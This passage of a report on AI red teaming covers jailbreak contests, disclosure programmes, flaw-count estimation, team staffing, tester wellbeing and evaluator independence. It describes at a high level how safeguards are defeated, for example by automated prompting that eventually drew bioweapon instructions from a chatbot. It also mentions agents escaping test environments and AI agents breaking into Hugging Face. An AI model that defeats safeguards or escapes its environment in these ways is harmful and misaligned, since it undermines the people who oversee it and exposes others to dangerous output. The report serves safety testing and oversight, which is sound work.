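Each company received the successful attacks on its own models and on openly available ones, while AISI and CAISI received everything. The public got the testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, all of which had failed against every closed model. This arrangement gives defenders most of the benefit without handing criminals a list of working attacks, but outside researchers can't check most of the data.

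### From one contest to a standing Arena

A contest that ends after three weeks has the same weakness as a testing campaign before launch, so Gray Swan began to repeat its contest. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection AI, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. Gray Swan designs new scenarios for each round, so a lower success rate in a later round could mean either safer models or harder scenarios. Reusing a few secret scenarios would help distinguish between these explanations.

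In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with its largest contest yet. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI funded $300,000 in prizes for indirect prompt injection, with new scenarios each week until 2 November. The public Arena offers only models with their safeguards on, but vetted testers who have signed NDAs sometimes attack models without safeguards in private arenas.

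Participants may use AI agents, but a person must direct each one. Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent, and it watches for signs that an agent has escaped its simulated environment.

Finding enough good testers has become harder. The best performer in the original Arena was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at persuading models to break their rules. Attacking an agent now takes more technical skill, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told *Fortune* that fewer people are both able and willing to do it. OpenAI's GPT-Red has outperformed human competitors on one set of contest scenarios, but people may still think of attacks that an automated red-teamer misses. Gray Swan has added beginners' challenges and certificates, and invites its best performers to do paid testing.

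### Partners without a prize

Competitions reward attacks that a judge can score quickly, so they are less suited to problems that take a year to study or require knowing a particular language well. Microsoft announced its External Red Team Alliance in July 2026 for such work. According to Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, the company has given money to 18 university laboratories on six continents, with no conditions on what they study or produce. It is also building a network of specialists who can join its red team when a test needs their expertise.

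One of the university groups, at NYU (2026), received $25,000. If all 18 received the same, the total would be $450,000, about 2% of what Microsoft paid in bounties that year. The gifts leave the laboratories independent of Microsoft's product plans, but nothing requires them to test a Microsoft model or requires Microsoft to fix the flaws they find.

OpenAI's network is closer to a pool of contractors. The company selects members through applications and calls on them when it wants a test, and some contribute as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. A network whose members work so few hours can supply rare expertise, but it can't test models continuously.

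### Estimating the flaws nobody has found

The overlap method could show how many flaws a company and government testers have both missed. It works for any two teams that separately test the same version of a model. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains the method using the example of counting animals. Biologists catch and tag some animals, release them, and later catch a second group. If many of the second group have tags, the population is probably small.

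In the earlier example, the company's team found 30 flaws and the government's team 20, with 12 on both lists. The second team had therefore found 40% of the first team's flaws. If it had also found 40% of all the flaws, its 20 would be 40% of the total, which gives the estimate of 50. In general,

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers each team finds, *m* is the number they share and *N* is the estimated total. The example left about 12 flaws unseen, but with numbers this small, chance matters a great deal. A standard 95% interval for the total reaches about 61, so the number unseen could be anywhere from none to 23.

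Teams with similar methods make the estimate too low. If both start from the same published jailbreaks, they will tend to find the same flaws, and the overlap might be 18 instead of 12, which lowers the estimate to about 33. Since the teams have found 32 between them, it looks as if only one flaw is left, although the model is no safer.

The estimate leaves out flaws that neither team can find. If the model has another 50 flaws that appear only when it reads images, and neither team tests images, the true total is 100 but the estimate is still 50.

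Studies of software inspection found the same bias. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, report that capture-recapture underestimates the number of remaining faults because software doesn't fully meet the method's assumptions. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concludes that no version of the method is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. A developer should therefore treat a two-team estimate as a likely minimum and choose teams that work differently.

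The estimate can also be too high. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) points out that it is often unclear whether two software crashes have the same cause. The problem is worse for jailbreaks, because anyone can reword them. If the two teams count every wording as a separate flaw, they might have only 2 findings in common, and the estimate would rise to 300. The teams need to agree on what counts as the same flaw before they compare lists.

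Another approach, mentioned in *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020), is to plant flaws and see how many the testers find. A developer could weaken a private copy of its safeguards in ten places. If the testers find only four, they have probably missed many of the real flaws too, at least those of a similar kind.

For a large competition, it may be easier to estimate how soon the next new technique will appear. *STADS* (2018) does this with a formula from ecology. The chance that the next observation belongs to an unseen species is roughly the number of species seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. Suppose organisers sort 1,000 successful attacks by technique and find that 30 techniques appear only once. About 3% of further successes should then involve a new technique. If only one technique appears once, the figure is 0.1%, and more of the same testing will reveal few new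 techniques.

This would be a useful addition to the results of Dziemian and colleagues, who found that successes against each model rose almost in a straight line as attempts accumulated, with no sign of levelling off. But they removed only exact duplicates, so rewording old attacks would have produced the same line as inventing new ones.

### Who can report a jailbreak?

People who find a jailbreak outside a competition may have nowhere to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers have no safe and reliable way to do so. Rich Barton-Cooper works at MATS, an AI safety research nonprofit, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers and governments.

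Researchers found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report jailbreaks. For weapons-related jailbreaks, both companies require researchers to apply and sign an NDA. Anthropic's NDA covers even flaws the company has already fixed, unless it agrees to disclosure. The companies grade the reports themselves, by standards that researchers can't see. A company that advertises how well its model resisted outside testers has a reason to grade harshly.

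Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) left jailbreaks out of their disclosure programmes. Google argues that such problems need long-term work and directs users to the feedback buttons in its products, which give no way to explain how a jailbreak works. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

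Anthropic's newer channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 shows that more open rules are possible. Anyone can submit a report without an NDA, tell other affected companies and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. But the company doesn't pay for these reports, and the channel covers only hacking. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic opened it because of pressure from the US government, not because hacking is more dangerous than biological weapons.

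Under one proposal, companies would publish their grading standards, accept reports all year and let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is repaired or a fixed delay has passed. NDAs would still cover the full prompts and the harmful answers. Later, an independent clearinghouse would receive reports, grade them, alert every affected company and publish how long repairs took.

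The case against permanent secrecy is strong once a company has fixed the flaw, but weaker while close variations of the attack still work, which may be for a long time. AISI expected to find more jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 even after OpenAI had blocked the ones AISI reported, so a general description of an old attack might lead someone to a new one. Publishing the severity and repair time first, and the technique later, would give the public most of what it needs to judge the company, with less risk of helping attackers.

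### The cost of an open door

In September 2025, AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) endorsed bounty and disclosure programmes for jailbreaks. Their advice drew partly on AISI's experience of judging the Gray Swan competition, according to Professional Security. They hoped the programmes would keep safeguards up to date after release and encourage responsible reporting.

A programme for reporting flaws does not by itself make a model safer. Sorting and managing the reports could also be expensive, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. A company should have good basic security and fix the weaknesses it already knows about before it invites outsiders to look for more. It should also state clearly what counts as a success and make reports easy to reproduce, for example by giving each conversation an identifier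 that testers can quote.

AI has made bug reports harder to sort, because it lets people produce plausible ones in bulk. In July 2026, GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after a flood of such reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Restricting entry saves staff time, but it keeps out the unknown researchers that an open programme is meant to reach.

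A demanding form can also discourage careless reports, though it may put off careful researchers too. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers told them that a useful report states the exact model version and how the tester accessed it, but most forms ask only for the model's name. Only three of the systems allowed anonymous reports.

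### Legal protection for testers

Testing someone else's AI system can break its terms of use, and sometimes the law. In 2022, the US Justice Department announced it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. Someone who gets a chatbot to produce dangerous instructions may not have broken into anything, so it is unclear whether the work counts as security research.

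Companies can fill part of this gap with a "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow certain rules. An earlier review of seven leading AI developers, summarised by Stanford HAI, found that none offered comprehensive protection, and that companies sometimes suspended the accounts of people who reported flaws. HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January. Companies that adopt it agree not to sue, to waive some of their terms of use, and to support researchers if someone else brings a claim over authorised work.

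The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls. If a researcher tests one company's agent by planting a harmless instruction in a document on another company's file-sharing service, the agent's developer may have authorised the test, but the file-sharing company has not. A private promise also cannot prevent a prosecutor from bringing charges.

Even with good intentions, a researcher who checks whether an image model will produce child sexual abuse material could commit a crime just by keeping the evidence. Only one of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues examined gave guidance on such cases.

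### One flaw, several companies

A jailbreak found in one company's model often works on others, especially if the original target was well defended. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on other models. Between 44% and 81% worked, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen never worked on Opus. A report about the best-defended model may therefore be the most useful to every other developer, but the researcher's NDA may not clearly allow sharing it with them.

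Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to send one flaw report to several organisations at once. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) explain in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that the system was still a demonstration when it was released on 1 July 2026, and that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports. One recipient is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled software flaws since 1988. Its experts review a report, arrange disclosure with the affected companies where warranted, and can issue a public notice with a standard identification number. Mboizi (2026) describes a separate industry proposal in *Open Secure AI Alliance Proposes SAFE Framework for AI Security Incidents*, under which companies would share findings after security incidents involving agents.

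Sharing a report raises the question of when to publish it. Suppose three companies have the same flaw and need one, three and twelve weeks to repair it. If the researcher publishes when the fastest has finished, the slowest company's users are exposed to a public attack for eleven weeks. If everyone waits for the slowest, that company has little reason to hurry, and attackers who already know the flaw can keep using it. A coordinator could set a deadline of, say, six weeks and expect any company that misses it to block the affected feature until the repair is ready.

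## Who does the work and how many people it takes

Someone has to check every report a company receives and repair every confirmed flaw. A standing programme also needs people who attack the model when no reports arrive. As of late 2026, software can do much of the attacking and sorting, but people still decide what to look for, judge the difficult cases and make sure repairs happen.

### Six jobs

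One person may do several of these jobs, especially in a small company.

| Job | Main work | What software can now do | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Finds ways past the safeguards | Writes and refines thousands of attacks | Choosing targets, inventing attacks outside the software's rules |
| Domain expert | Judges whether an answer on, say, biology would help a criminal | Grades routine answers | Writing the grading standard, settling disputes |
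| Safeguard engineer | Retrains models, adjusts classifiers, limits tools | Generates training examples, reruns tests | Choosing a repair that honest users can live with |
| Incident responder | Contains an attack in progress | Blocks requests, pauses a job | Deciding whether to shut down a service and whom to tell |
| Triage staff | Check reports and rate their severity | Groups duplicates, tries to reproduce attacks | Ambiguous reports, disputes with researchers |
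| Coordinator | Gives each flaw an owner and a deadline | Tracks deadlines | Overruling a manager who wants to launch anyway |

The coordinator has the most influence on whether testing leads to repairs. Auditors found that nobody at the Pentagon was responsible for this, and the same flaws stayed open for years. A coordinator who can only send reminders will not persuade a product manager to postpone a launch, so the job should include the power to delay a release or switch off a feature. A senior executive could still overrule the coordinator, but only in writing. Even that power achieves little if staff fear punishment for reporting a flaw or speaking to an outside evaluator.

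*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) recommends that AI red teams adopt a practice from network security, where the red team and the organisation it attacks agree beforehand on goals, rules and reporting. The organisation then keeps the red team informed about what happens to its findings.

In many companies, people do these jobs alongside their main work. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) describes industry red teaming as work shared among policy analysts, domain experts, product managers and AI researchers, and says this work competes with product releases for time. A product manager who tests part-time will probably stop in the weeks before a launch, when testing is most urgent.

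Incident response is hard to do part-time. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one responder at a desk around the clock takes about six people who each work 30 productive hours. A smaller company can have staff on call at night and let software pause suspicious activity until someone responds.

### What people do when software attacks

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared automated and manual attempts at the same AI hacking challenges and found that automated attempts succeeded more often on most of them, particularly those that called for systematic search. People sometimes did better when a challenge needed a creative idea.

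Automated attackers have since become much stronger. OpenAI's GPT-Red beat human competitors by a wide margin on one set of contest scenarios. In a separate test with ten data-theft tasks, Wallace and colleagues found that an ordinary GPT-5.5 matched GPT-Red on the easy tasks but stalled on the harder ones. They found that GPT-Red responds well to a few examples or general advice on strategy, so a skilled person can direct it towards a new idea and leave the variations to the software.

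The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report, describes four AISI testers trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make a biological weapon. They first asked in various ways, but the chatbot refused. They then used their own algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts, and eventually it answered.

The instructions people write for an automated attacker affect what it finds. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 190 of them automated, and found that the instructions differed in 13 ways. They then took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm, at three levels of detail. The broadest level might name only "physical harm", while the narrowest named a particular poison. An AI attacker wrote 100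 attacks for each of the 45 versions and tried them on five models, for a total of 22,500 attacks.

The broadest and the most specific instructions led to more successful attacks than those in between. Short and long instructions worked better than medium-length ones, and instructions with examples worked better than those without. Instructions that defined the harm worked less well than those that didn't. The results for length, examples and definitions are less certain because they depend on only five original texts, which also differed in other ways. The study counted successful attacks but not how many different kinds of attack there were.

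A company that gives its automated attacker the same instructions all year will keep testing for much the same weaknesses. Someone should rewrite the instructions regularly and record the changes, since a drop in successful attacks might come from the new wording rather than from better safeguards.

People also need practice to direct and check these tools. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should support human judgment and help testers keep their skills. A team that never attacks by hand may stop noticing when its software misses something.

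### Seventeen interviews in China

Companies seldom let outsiders watch their red teams, so researchers mostly rely on interviews. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who attacked AI models or worked closely with those who did. They found participants through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, and through referrals from the first participants. Two early interviews helped them refine their questions, and the other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average. Two researchers labelled the transcripts and grouped the labels into themes.

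The participants included company employees, contractors, university researchers and people on government projects. Their average age was 26, only two were women, and more than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience.

In several organisations, the same people did both red-team and blue-team work. One safety researcher described reading about new threats, simulating attacks, analysing the results and sending suggested fixes to other departments. Combining the roles looks like purple teaming, but some of these teams did so because they were short of staff.

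The red-teamers had little contact with users. When Ren and colleagues asked them whom they were trying to protect, they gave vague answers, such as teenagers or "only consumers". One company did recruit aggressive users to join its attacks.

Eleven of the 15 red-teamers in the main interviews had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on them. They complained that the tools were inaccurate or didn't suit their work. A contractor who needed large amounts of convincing misinformation had more success with ChatGPT, which he used to rewrite each false story in many ways. His small red team then began to lead the exercises that the blue team had dominated.

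The interviews also show how managers can undermine a test. Red teaming usually started after developers had finished the software, when a serious finding meant expensive changes. In one exercise, six junior attackers faced 17 senior defenders, and by the fifth day the attackers' boss was hinting that they should let the defenders win. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed only to avoid being the least compliant in its industry, not to be safe.

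The finding about automated tools is probably the most outdated. The interviews took place before OpenAI announced GPT-Red, and by 2026 even a small company could run a free scanner. The complaint about accuracy may still apply to subtle harms, since an automated grader at OpenAI once marked ordinary Chinese characters as a rule violation.

The findings about managers and users are probably less dated because they depend less on technology. *PersonaTeaming* still described competition with release schedules in May 2026. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a newer study based on interviews with 22 practitioners, isn't a direct follow-up because it concentrated on how they build datasets and evaluate models.

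A sample of seventeen people, recruited partly through friends, is enough to identify problems but not to estimate how common they are. Some of the problems may also be worse in China than elsewhere. One participant tested a government chatbot against an official list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms. A red team that works through such a list will miss harms that aren't on it.

### One team, two teams or a core with visitors

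A single mixed team is the fastest arrangement. An attacker who finds a flaw in the morning can ask an engineer on the same team for a fix and test it that afternoon. But the attackers soon learn how the defenders think. A red-teamer told Ren and colleagues that people who know how a model was trained look for flaws along the same lines, which makes them "less creative". Attackers may also go easier on a defence that a friend built.

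Separate teams that meet on a schedule keep more distance, so the attackers can develop an idea before anyone tells them why it won't work. If the teams meet weekly, they will discuss a flaw found at a random time three and a half days later on average, so they need a faster channel for urgent flaws. The attackers' ideas will also become familiar after a year or two unless their team hires new people.

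The third arrangement is a small permanent core that works with rotating outsiders. The core knows the system, maintains the regression suite and can fix flaws quickly. The outsiders bring new methods but need time to get access and learn how the product works. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given outside laboratories early versions of its models and let them apply their own methods. It also favours long relationships with them, which save time and build trust. But an outsider who returns every year gradually becomes an insider, so a company should replace some of its outsiders regularly.

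Ren and colleagues did not measure which arrangement finds or fixes more flaws. A core team with outsiders is probably the best compromise for a large developer, because the core team can handle routine repairs while new people look for what it has missed. A company with three security staff may need a mixed team, but it can still make sure that whoever built a defence isn't the only person to attack it, and hire an outsider for a week or two each year.

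### How many people does triage take?

Suppose a company receives 120 reports a week from researchers, users and its own automated attackers. If each takes an hour and a half to check, triage takes 180 hours a week. A full-time employee might have 30 productive hours a week after meetings, training and leave, so the company needs six people for triage, not counting the people who do repairs.

Now suppose 48 of the reports are duplicates that staff can recognise in 15 minutes. Software could save more time by grouping similar reports and trying each attack on a private copy of the model before a person looks at it.

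| How the company handles 120 reports | Hours a week | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff check every report in full | 180 | 6 |
| Staff close 48 duplicates in 15 minutes each and check the other 72 in full | 120 | 4 |
| Software groups and reproduces reports, and staff spend 5 minutes on each duplicate and 45 on each of the rest | 58 | 2 |

Letting the software close duplicates without human review would save only four hours a week. If the software wrongly closed one in 20 of the 72 distinct reports as duplicates, the company would lose between three and four reports a week, or almost 190 a year.

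Some weeks are also busier than average. If a new release doubles the reports to 240 for one week, six people checking every report in full would fall 180 hours behind and never catch up, because they have no spare time in a normal week. A seventh person would cut the backlog to 150 hours and give the team 30 spare hours a week, enough to clear it in five weeks.

Repairs can easily take more people than triage. If 12 of the week's 72 distinct reports reveal real flaws, and each takes 20 hours to fix and retest, the company needs 240 hours of engineering a week, or eight more people. Automated sorting reduces the triage team from six to two, but the company still needs those eight engineers. If it buys better sorting software without adding engineers, it may sort reports faster but leave the flaws unrepaired.

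### A proposed calendar

The following calendar is a proposal for a developer with a product in wide use. No study has tested these intervals.

| When | What happens | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | Automated attackers look for new flaws and rerun part of the regression suite | Software, with one attacker reading the results |
| After every significant change | The full regression suite and new attacks on whatever changed | Attackers and safeguard engineers |
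| Every week | A two-hour joint session to replay new attacks, compare what each side saw and assign repairs | Red team, blue team and coordinator |
| Every month | A full day on one feature or type of attack, with new instructions for the automated attackers | The same people and a domain expert |
| Twice a year | A blind test through ordinary accounts, followed by a joint replay | Outsiders, with only a small control team informed |

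The weekly session takes little staff time. Eight people meeting for two hours use 16 person-hours, about half of one person's productive week. Blind tests take more, and defenders start to expect them if they happen too often. They are still necessary because the other sessions can't show whether staff would notice an attack on an ordinary day.

The company should adjust how often it tests based on the results. If the monthly sessions keep finding serious flaws that the daily runs missed, it should hold sessions more often and update the automated attackers. If blind tests show that alerts go unread, it should add incident responders before adding more attackers.

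### Staff and pay at AISI

The AI Security Institute (AISI) offers its red-teamers between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, depending on level, according to *Misuse Red Team*, a job advertisement with a September 2026 deadline. Nearly half of the top salary is a "technical allowance" added to ordinary civil service pay. The institute also contributes 28.97% of the basic salary to a pension.

According to the advertisement, much of the job is now software development. New staff might build automated attacks, test the safeguards of leading models, or create a benchmark for spotting someone who develops a jailbreak over many conversations. The institute's research scientists choose the questions and design experiments, and its research engineers build the systems to run them, though staff can do both.

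A red-teamer at the middle of the institute's five pay levels earns about £110,000 a year. A core team of six would therefore cost about £660,000 a year in salaries and £107,000 in pension contributions, not counting computing and management.

The Star put AISI's staff at roughly 100 in May 2026, while AISI lists more than 100 technical staff, plus teams for policy, operations and strategy. Only some of the staff attack models. The British government has backed the institute with £360 million in total. CAISI, its American counterpart, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026.

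Even so, AISI struggles to recruit. Many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies for what some call a government "tour of duty". The Pentagon lost many of its best network testers to private companies for similar reasons. People on a tour of duty eventually leave, so a public red team has to keep good records of its methods and hire continually.

### The strain of looking for harm

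Some red-teamers work on tricking AI agents into sending the wrong file, which is no more upsetting than other security work. Others have to get a model to describe child abuse, torture or suicide, then read the output closely enough to document it.

Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that red-teaming differs from content moderation because red-teamers play the abuser and help create harmful material, while moderators review what others have posted. They cite red-teamers' reports of guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts, and an experiment in which people became stressed while giving electric shocks to a virtual character they knew wasn't real.

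There is little direct evidence about how the work affects red-teamers. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 67 people who worked with potentially harmful content, but only nine of them did any red teaming. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 South Korean graduates of regional universities who tested AI models for prejudice against that group. The participants reported stress and negative thoughts about their group, but also a sense of agency from helping to protect others. The researchers had excluded seven applicants with signs of trauma, so the results may understate the risk to people who start such work without screening.

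Most of the numbers on mental health come from content moderators. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) studied 166 moderators outside the United States and a smaller American group. In both samples, about a quarter of moderators scored above the threshold for probable post-traumatic stress disorder, and between 42% and 49% scored above the threshold for depression. Moderators who thought their workplace took wellbeing seriously tended to be less depressed.

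Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one company. Those who saw distressing material every day scored about 4.5 points worse on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. This supports rotating the worst material so that nobody handles it daily, though a survey can't prove that the exposure caused the difference.

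Offering counselling may not be enough. In the same survey, moderators who used the company's wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma (trauma from other people's suffering), but their general distress was not significantly lower. Those who worried about confidentiality did worse on every measure. This may be because distressed people worry more, but a company can still remove one reason to worry by keeping counsellors independent of managers.

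Modest evidence supports resilience training. Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, followed 311 moderators whose employer gave them paid time for resilience sessions. Over about a year, secondary trauma did not rise significantly, but burnout increased slightly. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers worked for the moderators' employer. Only 131 moderators completed the final survey, and people who were struggling may have left before then.

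Changing how the material looks can also help. Savio and colleagues report that in some studies, blurring and filters reduced negative feelings without slowing the work. Blurring is little use to red-teamers who work with text, however. Showing moderators cute or awe-inspiring pictures during breaks was less successful, and experienced moderators reported more stress.

Pendse and colleagues suggest borrowing practices from other professions. Actors have routines for stepping out of a role. Red-teamers could similarly use a separate computer profile for attacks and talk to colleagues afterwards about how the work felt. Managers could vary assignments, as social work agencies do, and employ current or former red-teamers to look out for colleagues who are struggling. These ideas are inexpensive and plausible, but Pendse and colleagues did not test them on red-teamers.

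Automation can reduce people's exposure to the worst material by generating and grading it without a human reader. But someone still has to label examples to train the grader. One of the red-teamers in China described that labelling as mentally exhausting, and most of the companies in those interviews offered no formal psychological support.

Managers also need to watch who ends up with the worst work. At one Chinese company, men who disliked testing for pornography moved to other tasks or left, and managers gradually gave the work to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. A written rotation that lets people refuse a topic without giving a reason would make it harder to shift such work onto one group.

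## Independence, access and legal duties

Testers who work closely with a developer have more to lose if they displease it. A security firm that wants next year's contract may describe a serious flaw as moderate. A nonprofit that takes no money may still need the developer's permission to see unreleased models. This pressure can affect the results even if nobody lies, because testers decide which attacks to try, when to stop and how severe to rate a flaw, and a slight bias in each decision can add up.

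Joint teams also judge their own fixes. Red-teamers who helped design a fix know which attacks it should stop, so they may test it against those attacks and overlook others. If the fix fails, they have to admit their own idea was wrong.

The usual reply is that outsiders find less without access, as the joint exercises with AISI and CAISI suggest. But the developer decides who gets access. Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, and AISI had no power to require it.

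### METR inside Anthropic

In autumn 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to combine deep access with independence while investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It wasn't attacking the company's safeguards, but a red team working on the same terms would face the same conflicts.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said the true figure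 could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published report, and METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

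Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It had given a more general defence three weeks earlier in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company said that some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people, so it lets evaluators see that information and publish their reasoned conclusions.

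The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them in order to get the report. He also suggested that Congress subpoena the full version. Before the report came out, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, had raised a deeper problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argued that talk of "auditing" is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. An accountant can keep a client's books private because other accountants would apply the same standards to them. A private verdict is much less useful if experts still disagree about what the evidence means.

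With METR's disclosure, readers at least know how much they are taking on trust. Redactions don't always matter so much. METR also redacted parts of its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, but METR's Lucas Sato said none of this affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, likewise states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

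Access also let METR check what Anthropic had told the public. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it called a speed-up of more than twofold plausible. Using figures included only in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speed-up.

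### Did METR soften its findings?

METR's published criticism of Anthropic is evidence that it does not flatter its host. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk that its models could automate research. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but said the report did not adequately support that conclusion. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

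These reviews show that METR will criticise Anthropic in public, but they can't show whether it withheld other criticisms. They also can't show whether METR would reject the company's main conclusion if that meant losing access, because it agreed with that conclusion both times.

Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

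METR's record partly addresses the first complaint but not the other two. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that by October six METR employees had workspace and equipment at Anthropic. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. A team that takes no fee but uses Anthropic's offices and equipment meets the financial condition more easily than the operational one.

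### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on what a developer's employees feel free to tell them. On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

OpenAI said its investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). In a later statement, OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

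The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate how its AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July. He said talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable. The three wrote in a letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

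OpenAI has not said what the information was, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a rule on handling documents while doing their assigned job. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) treats the case as a dispute over how staff can work with outside evaluators, the issue that matters most for joint testing.

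The researchers also said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Joint testing depends on small, informal exchanges, such as a tester asking an engineer why a classifier's score dropped. An engineer who fears being fired will send the question to a lawyer, and the answer may arrive after the exercise has ended. Before the work starts, the company and the testers could agree in writing what staff may share, and name someone who must settle doubtful cases within a day. They could also log what is shared. This would protect employees from rules invented afterwards and help the company prove a genuine leak.

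### Keeping access without losing independence

Someone outside the joint team should decide when a flaw counts as repaired. The team can recommend closing it, but the person who signs off should have had no part in the fix and should not report to the manager whose launch depends on the decision. This adds little work, but it provides no independent check if that person reads only the team's own summary.

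A blind retest gives the person who signs better evidence. Suppose the company gives outside testers two copies of its system, A and B, without telling them which one contains the repair. They spend 20 hours attacking each copy, half of them starting with A and half with B, because what they learn on the first copy will help them attack the second. A grader who sees only the model's answers then decides which attacks worked. If the testers find 15 working attacks on the old copy and 14 on the repaired one, the repair has achieved very little. The company shouldn't tell the testers about the original attack, because they could use it to identify the repaired copy.

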